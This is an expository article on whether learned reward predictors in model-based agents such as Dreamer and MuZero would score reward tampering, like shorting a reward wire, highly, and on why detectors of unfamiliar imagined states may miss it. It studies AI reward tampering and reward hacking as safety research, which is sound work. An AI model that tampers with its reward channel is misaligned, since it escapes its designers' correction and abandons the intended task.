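# How learned reward predictors score reward tampering they never saw in training

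## Planning agents, reward predictors and the question

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives observations and a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Model-free agents learn only from real experience. Model-based agents also learn how their surroundings respond to actions, so they can predict where a course of action would lead before taking it. A reward predictor, or reward head, is a neural network that estimates how much reward a given situation brings. A model-based agent uses it to score each predicted future and favours the futures with high scores.

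The predictor learns from rewards the agent has received, but an imagined future may contain events that never occurred in that experience. One that particularly concerns AI safety researchers is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the equipment that delivers its reward. What reward would the predictor assign to a future that includes tampering if none occurred in training?

### The loop of a model-based agent

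Dreamer and MuZero, both largely the work of DeepMind researchers, are the standard examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation of Dreamer, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its world model learns to predict what follows from the agent's actions. An encoder compresses the current input, such as a camera image, into a short code, and a second network keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions. The code and memory together form the latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the situation. A dynamics predictor uses the memory, updated with a proposed action, to produce the next code without access to the next image. By repeating this step, the agent can simulate a sequence of future steps. The reward head reads the latent state at each step and outputs an expected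 reward. It has no other input, so any fact missing from the latent state cannot affect its output.

Rewards a few steps ahead are not enough to choose by, since an action may pay off much later. For this Dreamer has a value function (its "critic"), a separate network that estimates the total future reward from a state, with later rewards counting for slightly less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the field, gives the formula that joins the two networks:

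$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward head's output at imagined step $t$, $V(z_{t+1})$ is the value function's estimate at the next latent state, and $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.997 in Dreamer's third generation. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the calculation relies on the chain of predicted rewards rather than on the value function's estimates. The imagined stretch lasts 16 steps in this version of Dreamer, and the value function alone accounts for all reward after that. A third network, the actor, learns to pick actions that make the calculated total high.

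The reward head and the value function are easy to confuse, but they are trained on different targets. The reward head's targets are the rewards the agent actually received at each moment. The value function's targets include the reward head's outputs and the value function's own later estimates. An error in the reward head can therefore spread into the value function, even if the value function is trained perfectly.

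*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presents MuZero, which arranges the same parts differently. A representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes that state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes each hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which indicates promising moves. Before every real move, MuZero runs a tree search over imagined action sequences, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. It need not resemble the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

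Dreamer does no such search when it acts. Its actor outputs an action directly, because the comparison of futures happened earlier, while the actor trained on imagined trajectories. Here, "planner" means any procedure that selects actions for their high predicted return, which includes both designs. The difference matters little for this question, since in both cases the reward head scores futures that the agent has not experienced.

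### How the reward head learns

Training a reward head is a regression problem. The agent stores its real experience, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to shrink the gap between predicted and received reward. In the simplest version, with squared error, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\phi) = \sum_i \left(\hat{r}_\phi(s_i) - r_i\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the latent state at a recorded moment and $r_i$ the reward that arrived then. If the same latent state came with different rewards on different occasions, the best output for it is their average. MuZero uses squared error in board games and a classification loss in Atari, where it proved more stable. Dreamer's head spreads probability over a row of fixed values and reads off the weighted mean. These choices affect how smoothly training runs, but the targets stay the same. As Schrittwieser and colleagues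 put it, they "are simply the observed rewards".

The sum includes only recorded moments, so it does not measure the predictor's error at an imagined state that matches none of them. A design decision in Dreamer hints that the prediction at such a state may depend on how the network was initialised. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a reward head with random starting weights could output large rewards before it had learned anything, which delayed learning, so they now start its final layer at zero. At least early in training, the predicted reward came from the initialisation and had nothing to do with the task.

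A later version of Dreamer separates policy learning further from interaction with the environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, fitted a reward head to the rewards in the recordings, and then improved the policy entirely inside the model. The resulting agent obtained diamonds, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the game itself. During the last phase of training, the policy received only the reward head's predicted rewards, so no real rewards could correct the reward head's errors. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), a variant that drops image reconstruction, builds on the same framework.

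### The reward channel and tampering with it

An agent receives reward as a number. In the physical world, that number comes through a reward channel, which includes a sensor or human rater, a program that turns their information into a score, wires, and a place in memory. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled failures of this channel by giving every state two rewards: the true reward, which reflects what the designers intended, and the observed reward, which the agent receives. A "corruption function" turns the true reward into the observed reward, and in a healthy state it changes nothing. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower state, the corruption function returns the maximum reward, whatever the true reward is.

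True and observed reward can differ even when the channel is undamaged. In another of their examples, a boat in a racing game circles a lagoon and repeatedly hits the same targets, scoring highly while losing the race. The scoring program runs as written, but its designers specified the wrong reward. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call this reward gaming and distinguish it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. They say the agent could interfere with the human feedback, the observations that feed the reward computation, the code, or the machine register that holds the result.

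Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide reward tampering into two kinds. Tampering with the reward function alters the program that computes reward, its output, or the feedback that shapes it. Tampering with the reward function's inputs leaves the program intact but feeds it false information. They illustrate both in a small grid world where an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, two tiles set how much a rock and a diamond are worth. An agent that maximises observed reward steps on the tiles until both pay +1, then collects everything. In the other version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. It fills the view with them and goes to look at the goal area.

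Everitt and colleagues note that the standard mathematical description of an environment, with its states, actions and rewards, does not mark any part of the world as the reward function. The designers supply that interpretation. The learning algorithm treats a floor tile that changes the value of diamonds like any other tile. Similarly, a reward head fitted to states and rewards gets no label that distinguishes the reward channel from the task.

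### A button, a wire and a register

An example with four variables is enough to pose the problem. It extends a case Steven Byrnes (2025) raised in the discussion of *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, about an agent whose reward comes from a button on a wall with a wire behind it. Suppose a person watches the agent work and presses the button (B) when the task is done (outcome O). The press sends current through a hidden wire (W), and the current writes a 1 into a memory register (M), from which the agent's software reads the reward. If the task is not done, nobody presses the button, no current flows and the register holds 0. The chain always works during training, so the four variables are either all 1 or all 0.

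The agent could also open the wall and short the wire. In training it never does.

| Situation | O: task done | B: button pressed | W: current on wire | M: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untried: short the wire | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the 2021 taxonomy, the person at the button acts as the reward function, and shorting the wire tampers with that function's output. Staging a fake success to fool the person would be input tampering. When tampering imitates a familiar good outcome, the latent state looks like one that earned reward in training, so the reward head has similar examples to generalize from. It has no such examples for the shorted wire, because none in training combines an undone task with a live wire.

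The example leaves out errors that would occur in any real installation. Human raters make mistakes and buttons stick, and either would occasionally make the four variables differ in the training data. The example also makes the substantial assumption that the latent state of the agent's world model can represent shorting the wire.

### Three questions about one number

Discussions of this case often run together three things that the bottom row of the table keeps apart.

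If the agent shorted the wire, the register would hold 1 and the agent would receive a reward of 1. This depends only on the wiring, not on anything learned.

The question is what the reward head predicts for that future before anyone has tried it. The answer depends on the particular trained network and can't be determined from the wiring alone. The network was trained on the first two rows of the table, and its prediction for the third depends on how it generalizes from them.

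The designers built the agent to do the task, and in the bottom row the task is not done. They want the reward predictor to give that row a low number, because the planner will steer towards whatever scores well.

The first and third answers conflict. A score of 1 for tampering correctly forecasts the reward signal, but it is the worst possible guide to action because it leads the planner to tamper with the wiring. A score of 0 would be a bad forecast but would keep the agent at its task. The training loss measures only the quality of the forecast, so if someone recorded an episode with a shorted wire and added it to the data, regression would pull the head towards 1. A more accurate reward predictor is therefore not necessarily safer, and a high score on tampering is correct by the standard the network was trained on.

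The conflict arises in networks that forecast a reward signal produced elsewhere, such as the reward heads in Dreamer and MuZero. The planner uses their forecasts as a guide, and the roles of forecaster and guide coincide only while the reward channel is intact. By contrast, the reward model that Leike and colleagues propose learns from human feedback what people want and supplies the reward itself, so it is part of the reward channel. Several authors have also proposed a remedy for tampering in which the planner scores imagined futures directly with the current reward function instead of forecasting future signals.

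The middle question has three candidate answers. The score may be high, if the head's output in effect follows the wire or the register. It may be low, if the output follows the task or the button. Or it may be arbitrary, reflecting incidental features of the network and its training, so that two heads with equally good records could give quite different scores.

A planner compares futures, so the score at which it prefers tampering depends on the alternatives. Suppose honest work completes the task once within Dreamer's 16 imagined steps and earns a reward of 1, while a shorted wire stays shorted and the reward head gives it the same score $x$ at every step. With a discount of 0.997, the scores for the shorted wire add up to about $15.6x$. Ignoring what the value function adds at the end, tampering has the higher return once $x$ exceeds roughly 0.064, which would look like a near-zero prediction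 at any single step. If honest work instead earned 1 at every step, $x$ would have to exceed 1.

### Why the score before the act matters

The planner uses the head's current predictions to decide whether to short the wire, and either decision tends to perpetuate itself. If the predicted score is too low to compete with other plans, the agent leaves the wire alone and never collects the data that would raise the score. If the score is high, the agent shorts the wire and receives 1, and training on that result keeps the score high.

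Byrnes makes this point with an analogy to addictive drugs. Many people avoid a drug because they do not want to become addicted, although the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. They decide using the estimate they hold before the first dose. After the first dose, the estimate changes, and so does their behaviour. Byrnes states the argument in terms of the value function and treats "learned reward model" as another name for it. In Dreamer and MuZero, the value and reward predictions are separate outputs, but both enter the planner's total, and neither was trained on data from the shorted wire.

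An agent that keeps learning while it acts has some protection. Byrnes observes that a novel act is novel only once, because the agent then learns from its result, and he expects such an agent to spend little time in truly unfamiliar situations. He names two exceptions, irreversible acts and states the agent deliberately avoids exploring. Shorting the wire can fall under either, depending on how the reward predictor scores it. Dreamer's training also rewards some randomness in the actor's choices, so an agent might reach the wire by chance despite a low score, though random choices are unlikely to produce the long series of steps needed to open a wall.

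Designers face a similar difficulty when they try to correct the agent. Leike and colleagues note that feedback on an agent's behaviour is "only reactive", because it concerns outcomes that have already occurred. With tampering, one of those outcomes is that the designers lose the means of correcting the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that the original reward function cannot penalise the agent once it has been replaced. In the example, the person can stop pressing the button to withhold reward, but the register will still read 1.

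Planning could in principle turn this to the designers' advantage. A planner can reject a bad act because of its predicted score, before the act does any harm. Leike and colleagues count this among the attractions of model-based agents, provided the reward estimates are accurate for actions the agent has never taken. Accuracy is not enough for a forecaster like the reward head, because the accurate estimate for the shorted wire is 1.

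## What makes a tampered state unfamiliar to the predictor

The reward head takes a latent state as input, and a shorted wire can affect that state only through the camera, the encoder and the dynamics model. Tampering may be unfamiliar at one of these stages but not at others. For example, the camera image may look like nothing in the training data while the latent state looks like thousands of earlier ones, or the reverse. The phrase "unlike anything in training" therefore means little without a specified representation.

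### The wire in plain view

Suppose the agent has unscrewed a panel, and its camera shows the bare wire touching a battery. No training image contained anything similar. If the encoder captures the difference, the head receives a latent state far from any in its training data. It still predicts a reward, but the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates.

The facts behind the image are less unfamiliar than the image itself, because during training the wire sometimes carried current and the task was sometimes undone, though never both at once. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of omission a "combinatorial gap". It compares the combinations of values that occurred in training with all those that could be assembled from values that occurred separately. The four variables of the button example allow 16 combinations. Training included two, and the shorted wire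 is one of the other 14.

Each value in that combination is familiar, but the image may still be new because a camera merges the separate facts into a single picture. Nam and colleagues point out that an encoder may recover the facts correctly from training images but fail to recover them from an unfamiliar mixture.

### The wire out of view

Now suppose the agent closes the panel and turns around. The camera shows a room with an undone task, as it did in many failed episodes, so nothing in the image is new even though the register holds 1.

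Dreamer's latent state also includes a running memory, which could record what the agent did to the wire. But no image or reward in training depended on a shorted wire, so storing that information would not have reduced the training loss. Without that record, the latent state is the same as after an ordinary failure, and the reward head outputs about 0, although the reward is 1.

More training data would not necessarily correct the forecast, because two things can change between training and tampering. Let $z$ be the latent state and $r$ the reward. In an input shift (also called covariate shift), the agent encounters new values of $z$, but the rule $p(r \mid z)$ that links state to reward stays the same. A correct reward head then exists, even if the training data were too narrow for the predictor to learn it. In a rule change, the same $z$ comes with a different reward than before.

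Which of the two happens when the agent shorts the wire depends on what the latent state includes:

| Latent state includes | Rule in training | After shorting the wire, task undone | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, button, wire, register | Reward equals register | Register 1, reward 1 | The inputs; the rule still holds |
| Task, button | Reward equals button | Button 0, reward 1 | The rule; the inputs are familiar |

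In the bottom row, no function of the task and the button can be right both before and after the tampering. Suppose someone adds tampered episodes to the data, so that a fraction $q$ of all moments with an undone task come from after the wire was shorted. The output with the lowest squared error for those moments is $q$, which leaves an average squared error of $q(1-q)$ however large the network is. If $q = 0.5$, the head outputs 0.5 and is wrong by 0.5 every time.

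A current sensor on the wire would distinguish the two cases and make a single rule work again. But an accurate head would then give the shorted wire a score of 1.

### A new scene with a familiar code

The evidence can also be lost inside the network. The camera may record an open panel, but an encoder that has only ever processed closed walls may still output the code for a closed wall. The head then receives the same input as if the wire had been hidden, and predicts whatever reward came with that code in training.

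Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, observed this kind of failure in a 350-million-parameter model based largely on the Dreamer design that learned Minecraft from recordings. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, trained the model on 200 of them and held out ten. They describe a world model as a chain of an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. A mistake at one stage carries into later stages.

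Perceptual hallucination is their term for a failure of the encoder and decoder. For example, the pair may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data. This happens before the model predicts anything. On a standard measure of image fidelity, reconstructions scored 38.3 decibels for familiar tasks and 17.3 for unfamiliar ones. The scale is logarithmic, so the squared pixel error was more than a hundred times larger for unfamiliar tasks.

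A latent state can contain details that its decoder fails to reconstruct. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder alongside MuZero and found that the ball was missing from its reconstructions of the Atari game Breakout. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball. A thin wire might also be missing from the decoded image but present in the latent state that the head takes as input.

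The encoder's training data also matter. Hansen and Wang tested four ready-made encoder-decoder pairs trained on much larger datasets. The best pair did as well on the unfamiliar tasks (36.6 decibels) as on the familiar ones (36.5). An agent with such an encoder would probably represent an open wall faithfully. Its reward head, trained only on the agent's own experience, would then have to score an accurate but unfamiliar code.

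### A future the dynamics model cannot produce

Before the agent touches the wire, it has no image of the result to encode, so its dynamics model must predict the resulting state without any recorded transition for that action.

Nam and colleagues give a simple proof that a perfect training record is no help here. Suppose the agent always takes the action $\pi(z)$ in state $z$, and the true dynamics are $T^{*}(z,a)$. Consider the predictor

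$$\hat{T}(z,a) = T^{*}(z,\pi(z))$$

A predictor that ignores the proposed action $a$ and returns the result of the usual one has zero training error, because the data contain only usual actions. If the agent always walked past the wall in training, this predictor would predict that the agent walks past even when the proposed action is to open the wall. The reward head would give that predicted future an ordinary score.

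Real networks come close to this extreme. Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions in a batch, so that the model received the wrong action for each transition, and measured how much its prediction error rose. The error rose by 12 percent on the ten unfamiliar tasks, just above the 10 percent threshold below which they count a model as ignoring the action. After they fine-tuned the model on data from those tasks, shuffling roughly doubled the error in most versions.

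The dynamics model may also predict an event that doesn't happen. In one of their examples, it predicts that the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. It could make a similar mistake in the button example. In training, the task was always finished when the wire carried current, so the model might predict that the task is done after the wire is shorted. The head would give that state a score of 1, which matches the reward the agent would really receive, but only because the model wrongly predicted that the task was done.

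Encoder errors and dynamics errors need different fixes. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the dynamics model, on data from random actions in the new tasks, its imagined videos scored 11.3 decibels below a baseline that repeated the last frame. When they also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder, the videos scored 2.7 decibels above that baseline.

Nam and colleagues separated the stages another way, by replacing the encoder with the simulator's true state. They trained models on four tasks and tested them on eight variants that recombine familiar states and actions. In the task Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In one variant, the agent only has to move to a corner without touching the block. LeWorldModel, which learns its own encoder, succeeded on 84.7 percent of attempts at the original task and 27.3 percent at the variant. A transformer of the same family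 that received the true state succeeded on 92.7 percent at the original and 100 percent at the variant, so LeWorldModel did poorly on the variant because of its representation. But a related model whose codes must reveal the agent's last action scored about 85 percent on both.

Variants that involved contact were harder. In one, the agent had to rotate the block and place it across the target. Even with the true state, the transformer succeeded on only 70.7 percent of attempts, and its short-range prediction error was 476 times larger than on the original task, though still small in absolute terms. Tampering with a wire also involves contact, but it requires an action the agent has never taken, whereas these variants use only familiar actions. The dynamics model therefore has more to extrapolate when it predicts tampering than in any of these tests.

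### Detecting an unfamiliar future

If a designer could tell that an imagined state was unreliable, the planner could disregard the head's score for it. Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that need no labels. The first is how far a predicted code moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the model's estimate changes during the steps that generate the next code. The third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Hansen and Wang adjust all three for the amount of motion in the scene, which would otherwise inflate them.

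On 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal's correlation with the quality of the imagined video was about 0.8 in absolute value. The signals were also tested on picking out the tasks where the model failed, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for physically implausible rollouts. A baseline that measured only motion scored 0.80 and 0.93, so the signals added something for ignored actions but almost nothing for implausible rollouts. These results also come from thinly covered parts of familiar tasks, and recognizing a shorted wire as unfamiliar when no agent has ever shorted one is a more demanding test.

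*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes imagined states that no action could produce, such as one where a wall dissolves, from possible states that the chosen action would not produce. This distinction bears directly on tampering. The paper's detector learns from real transitions which states can follow the current one, and flags predictions far from those states. On the same scale from guessing to perfect separation, it scored 0.80 in one navigation environment and 0.69 in another.

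This kind of detector is poorly suited to the agent that proposes to open the wall and imagines walking past it, because walking past is possible and the detector would accept the imagined state. Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge that an error leading to another valid state looks the same as a valid alternative future. They also built a check on whether the imagined transition fits the proposed action, but it scored 0.49, no better than chance. They attribute this to the world model, which receives the action as input and so tends to produce transitions that fit the action even when those transitions are wrong. Such a check might more easily catch errors from a model that ignored the action, but they did not test this.

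### The record of MuZero's model

Earlier work had measured the effect of unfamiliar behaviour without separating it by stage. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two small control problems, and 20 on Breakout. From states the agents had visited, they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two. For each sequence, they compared the discounted sum of the model's predicted rewards with the sum of rewards from the real environment. The comparison left out the value function, so it tests the reward predictions that a planner would add up.

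The less likely a sequence was under the agent's own policy, the larger the error. This pattern appeared in all three environments and seemed to grow stronger with training. In another test, He and colleagues used models saved during training to evaluate the same agent's policies from different points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered five steps instead of ten.

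MuZero plays well despite this because its search seldom strays far from familiar behaviour. At each point in the search tree it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q$ is the return estimated so far, $N$ is the total number of visits to all actions at that point, $N_a$ is the number of visits to action $a$, and $c$ is about 1.25. The policy prior $\pi(a \mid z)$ is the probability the policy network gives the action before any search. After 50 total visits, an untried action with a prior of 0.001 gets a bonus of about 0.009, while an action with a prior of 0.5 that has received 24 of those visits still gets about 0.18.

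He and colleagues tested how much the prior mattered by replacing it with one that treated all actions alike, and replacing the value network with random imagined play. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. Measurements in Cart Pole showed that the learned prior helped by guiding the search to action sequences on which the model made smaller errors.

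If an agent has never touched the wire, its prior for doing so should be low, so the search might rarely reach the reward head's score for tampering. The low prior limits the search but doesn't change the score. The prior could also rise, because MuZero trains it to match the search's visit counts. If the search did find a high score for tampering, training would raise the prior for it.

Later studies have confirmed the inaccuracy. Guei and colleagues examined MuZero in two board games and three Atari games and found that errors generally grew as the model predicted further ahead, especially in the Atari games beyond the five steps used in training. Errors were also generally larger for states from the earliest stage of training, which the agent no longer visited. The researchers also found that planning can compensate for much of the inaccuracy, although very large search trees can still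 make play worse. This depends on most branches of the tree being roughly right. A planner that picks the highest score can also be led to the branch with the largest error.

The newer results also weaken an explanation specific to MuZero. He and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to models trained to reconstruct images or keep their latent states consistent. The 2026 experiments cover several such designs, which also lose accuracy or fail at planning on some unfamiliar combinations of states and actions. The combinations that cause these failures vary considerably between designs.

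### Error the reward head inherits

A wrong score for an imagined future can come from the reward head or from the latent state it receives. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a bound that separates the two. Let $\hat{r}_k$ be the predicted reward after $k$ imagined steps and $r_k$ the true one. Let $g_k$ be the largest gap that can have opened by then between the imagined and the correct latent state, with $g_0$ the gap at the start. Their result can be written in two parts:

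$$|\hat{r}_k - r_k| \le \epsilon_R + L_R\,g_k, \qquad g_k = \epsilon_F + L_F\,g_{k-1}$$

The term $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error the head makes when it receives the correct latent state. The term $L_R\,g_k$ bounds the error caused by the gap $g_k$ in the latent state, where $L_R$ limits how fast the head's output can change as the latent state changes. In the formula for the gap, $\epsilon_F$ is the most the dynamics model can add in one step, and $L_F$ limits how much each step can multiply an existing gap.

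In the proof, each step multiplies the gap by at most $L_F$ and adds at most $\epsilon_F$. The head turns the accumulated gap into an error of at most $L_R$ times the gap's size, then adds the head's own error.

For a numerical case, take an agent that starts from a correct latent state, with $\epsilon_F = 0.01$, $L_R = 2$ and $\epsilon_R = 0.02$. The largest possible reward error is then:

| $L_F$ | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps |
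|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.66 |

The head contributes 0.02 to the error limit at every step. After 15 steps, most of the limit comes from error in the imagined state, even when each step shrinks earlier errors. Actual errors may be much smaller than these upper limits. Still, a score of about 0.064 per step was enough to make tampering the better plan in the earlier comparison between one finished task and a wire that stays shorted. With $L_F = 1$ and no discounting, the limits for a 16-step future add up to 2.72, more than the reward of 1 for the honest work.

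The bound depends on constants that can be much larger than the errors measured in training once tampered states are included. Song and Cai define $\epsilon_F$ and $\epsilon_R$ as the largest errors over all latent states and actions, whereas training measures average errors on recorded ones. A reward head that is off by 0.02 on average in the recordings may be off by 0.8 at the shorted wire, in which case $\epsilon_R$ is at least 0.8 and the table no longer applies.

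The derivation also assumes that the true reward is a function of the latent state. When the latent state omits the wire, no single function of it gives the true reward both before and after tampering, however accurately the dynamics model predicts the latent state.

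## The claim that the training data leave the score undetermined

Suppose the encoder represents the open wall correctly and the dynamics model correctly predicts a live wire. The reward head then receives an accurate latent state that differs from every state in its training data. One position is that the training data do not determine the reward head's output for that state. This claim can be stated precisely and proved briefly, but it implies less than people sometimes conclude from it.

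### The claim and its proof

Let the training set consist of latent states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and let $s^*$ be a state not among them. For any number $r$, a flexible enough class of functions contains one that matches every training reward and outputs $r$ at $s^*$.

To prove it, take any function $f$ that fits the data, let $d$ be the distance from $s^*$ to the nearest training state, and define

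$$g(s) = f(s) + \bigl(r - f(s^*)\bigr)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s^*\rVert}{d}\right)$$

The last factor is 1 at $s^*$ and falls to 0 at distance $d$, so $g$ equals $f$ at every training state and equals $r$ at $s^*$. A class is "flexible enough" if it contains $g$ whenever it contains $f$. Standard neural network units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks with room for a few extra units qualify, because these units can compute such a correction exactly if distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences.

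The proof needs $s^*$ to differ from the training states, so it does not apply when the latent state omits the wire.

Very little flexibility is needed in the button example. Consider a predictor that only adds up weighted variables:

$$\hat{r} = w_O O + w_B B + w_W W + w_M M + b$$

The failed episodes force $b = 0$, and the successful ones force the four weights to add up to 1. The score for the shorted wire is $w_W + w_M$, which can be any number as long as $w_O + w_B$ equals 1 minus that number.

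### Five rules that fit every training row

The table lists five rules for the reward. The last three columns show the result of applying each rule to three kinds of tampering: shorting the wire, writing a 1 directly into the register, and faking a success so that the person presses the button.

| Reward equals | Training success | Training failure | Short the wire | Overwrite the register | Fool the person |
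|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (task done) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (button pressed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| W (current on wire) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M (register) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M, but −10 if W is on without B | 1 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 1 |

All five have zero training error, yet their scores for shorting the wire are 0, 0, 1, 1 and −10. The training data don't determine the reward for 14 of the 16 combinations, so even if the reward can only be 0 or 1, $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ rules fit the data, and exactly half of them give the shorted wire a score of 1.

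Designers might well want something like the rule with the penalty, even though it looks contrived. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward function could in principle prohibit all forms of tampering, provided the state captures tampering's effects. The rule in the table prohibits only one form and still gives full marks for overwriting the register.

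### Why more of the same data does not help

Ten billion more episodes with an intact channel would repeat the same two rows. Every rule in the table would still have zero error, so the loss would give training no reason to move from one to another. In Bayesian terms, each rule assigns the same probability to the data $D$, and the odds between any two stay where they began:

$$\frac{P(\text{reward} = O \mid D)}{P(\text{reward} = M \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{reward} = O)}{P(\text{reward} = M)}$$

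If the agent shorted the wire once and received a reward of 1, that would rule out O, B and the penalty rule. Overwriting the register would then distinguish W from M.

Less dramatic events are informative too. If the person forgets to press the button after a success, the reward is 0 and the task rule is wrong. If a technician disconnects the wire during a successful episode, the task rule and the button rule both fail. Any break in the chain counts against a rule that relies on an earlier link, but no accurate record can contradict the register rule, because the agent's software reads the reward from the register. The designers can therefore still hope for a low score partly because the data are uninformative.

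D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish structural failures from underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a structural failure, the training objective itself favours the wrong predictor, so all well-trained networks should share the fault. In underspecification, many predictors do equally well on data like the training data, and the training procedure returns one of them. The button example is underspecified while the chain is intact. If someone forgets to press the button a few times, the failure becomes structural, at least for the task rule, because regression then favours rules based on the button, wire or register.

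### Goodman's emeralds

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem about ordinary induction. An object is "grue" if it is observed before time $t$ and is green, or if it is not observed before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

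The penalty rule resembles grue because it matches the register rule in every case seen so far and differs from it in a case not yet seen. Both need an extra clause, but Goodman argued that this need depends on the vocabulary and so is no reason to reject a term as artificial. For someone who starts with grue and "bleen" (the counterpart of grue with the colours exchanged), "green" needs a clause about time.

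The reward head's rule is expressed in terms of its latent state. Suppose one coordinate of that state, $X$, equalled the register's value except when the wire was live without a button press, where it equalled −10. The penalty rule would then be "reward equals $X$", and the register rule would need an exception. Nobody expects a network to learn such a coordinate, but that expectation rests on knowledge of networks and how they train, not on the recorded rewards.

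### A no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

The rival rules concern the reward an agent would receive in a state it has not visited. That reward can also differ from the true reward, which is the one the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues (2017), who introduced the corruption function, prove that an agent cannot learn the true reward from experience without further assumptions.

The theorem is about regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knows the environment and acts optimally. The worst-case regret of a policy $\pi$ is its largest regret over a whole class of environments. If rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, then for every policy

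$$\text{Reg}(\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\pi')$$

No agent, however clever, can do more than twice as well as the worst possible agent by this measure.

In the longer version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues prove the theorem by pairing each environment with a mirror image. The mirror image replaces every true reward $x$ with $1 - x$ and changes the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both. Suppose it collects true reward $G$ over $T$ steps in the original, where the best and worst possible totals are $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$. Its regret there is $G_{\max} - G$. In the mirror image it collects $T - G$ and the best possible total is $T - G_{\min}$, so its regret is $G - G_{\min}$. The two regrets add up to $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$, so at least one of them is at least half that. Applying this to the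 environment with the largest $G_{\max} - G_{\min}$ gives the theorem.

In their shower robot example, the reward the robot observes in the shower may be corrupt, but if every corruption function is possible, the reward for baking cakes may be too. Visiting every state would not solve this problem, so trying out the shorted wire would show what the reward head should predict, but not whether the designers approve.

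The theorem depends on allowing every corruption function, which is a very pessimistic assumption. Everitt and colleagues consider two restrictions: some states are known to be safe, and at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. They then construct a class of environments that satisfies both restrictions, has plentiful high rewards, and lets the agent reach every state and stay there. Even in that class, an agent that maximises observed reward still suffers nearly the worst possible average regret, and so does an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward.

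An agent can do better if it can also learn about a state's reward from somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second cannot tell whether the true rewards are (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If each state also reveals the other's reward and both reports read (0, 1), then (0, 1) must be right, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, average regret falls to zero for an agent that maximises expected true reward, provided it can learn about each state either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states, so that accurate reports outnumber corrupt ones.

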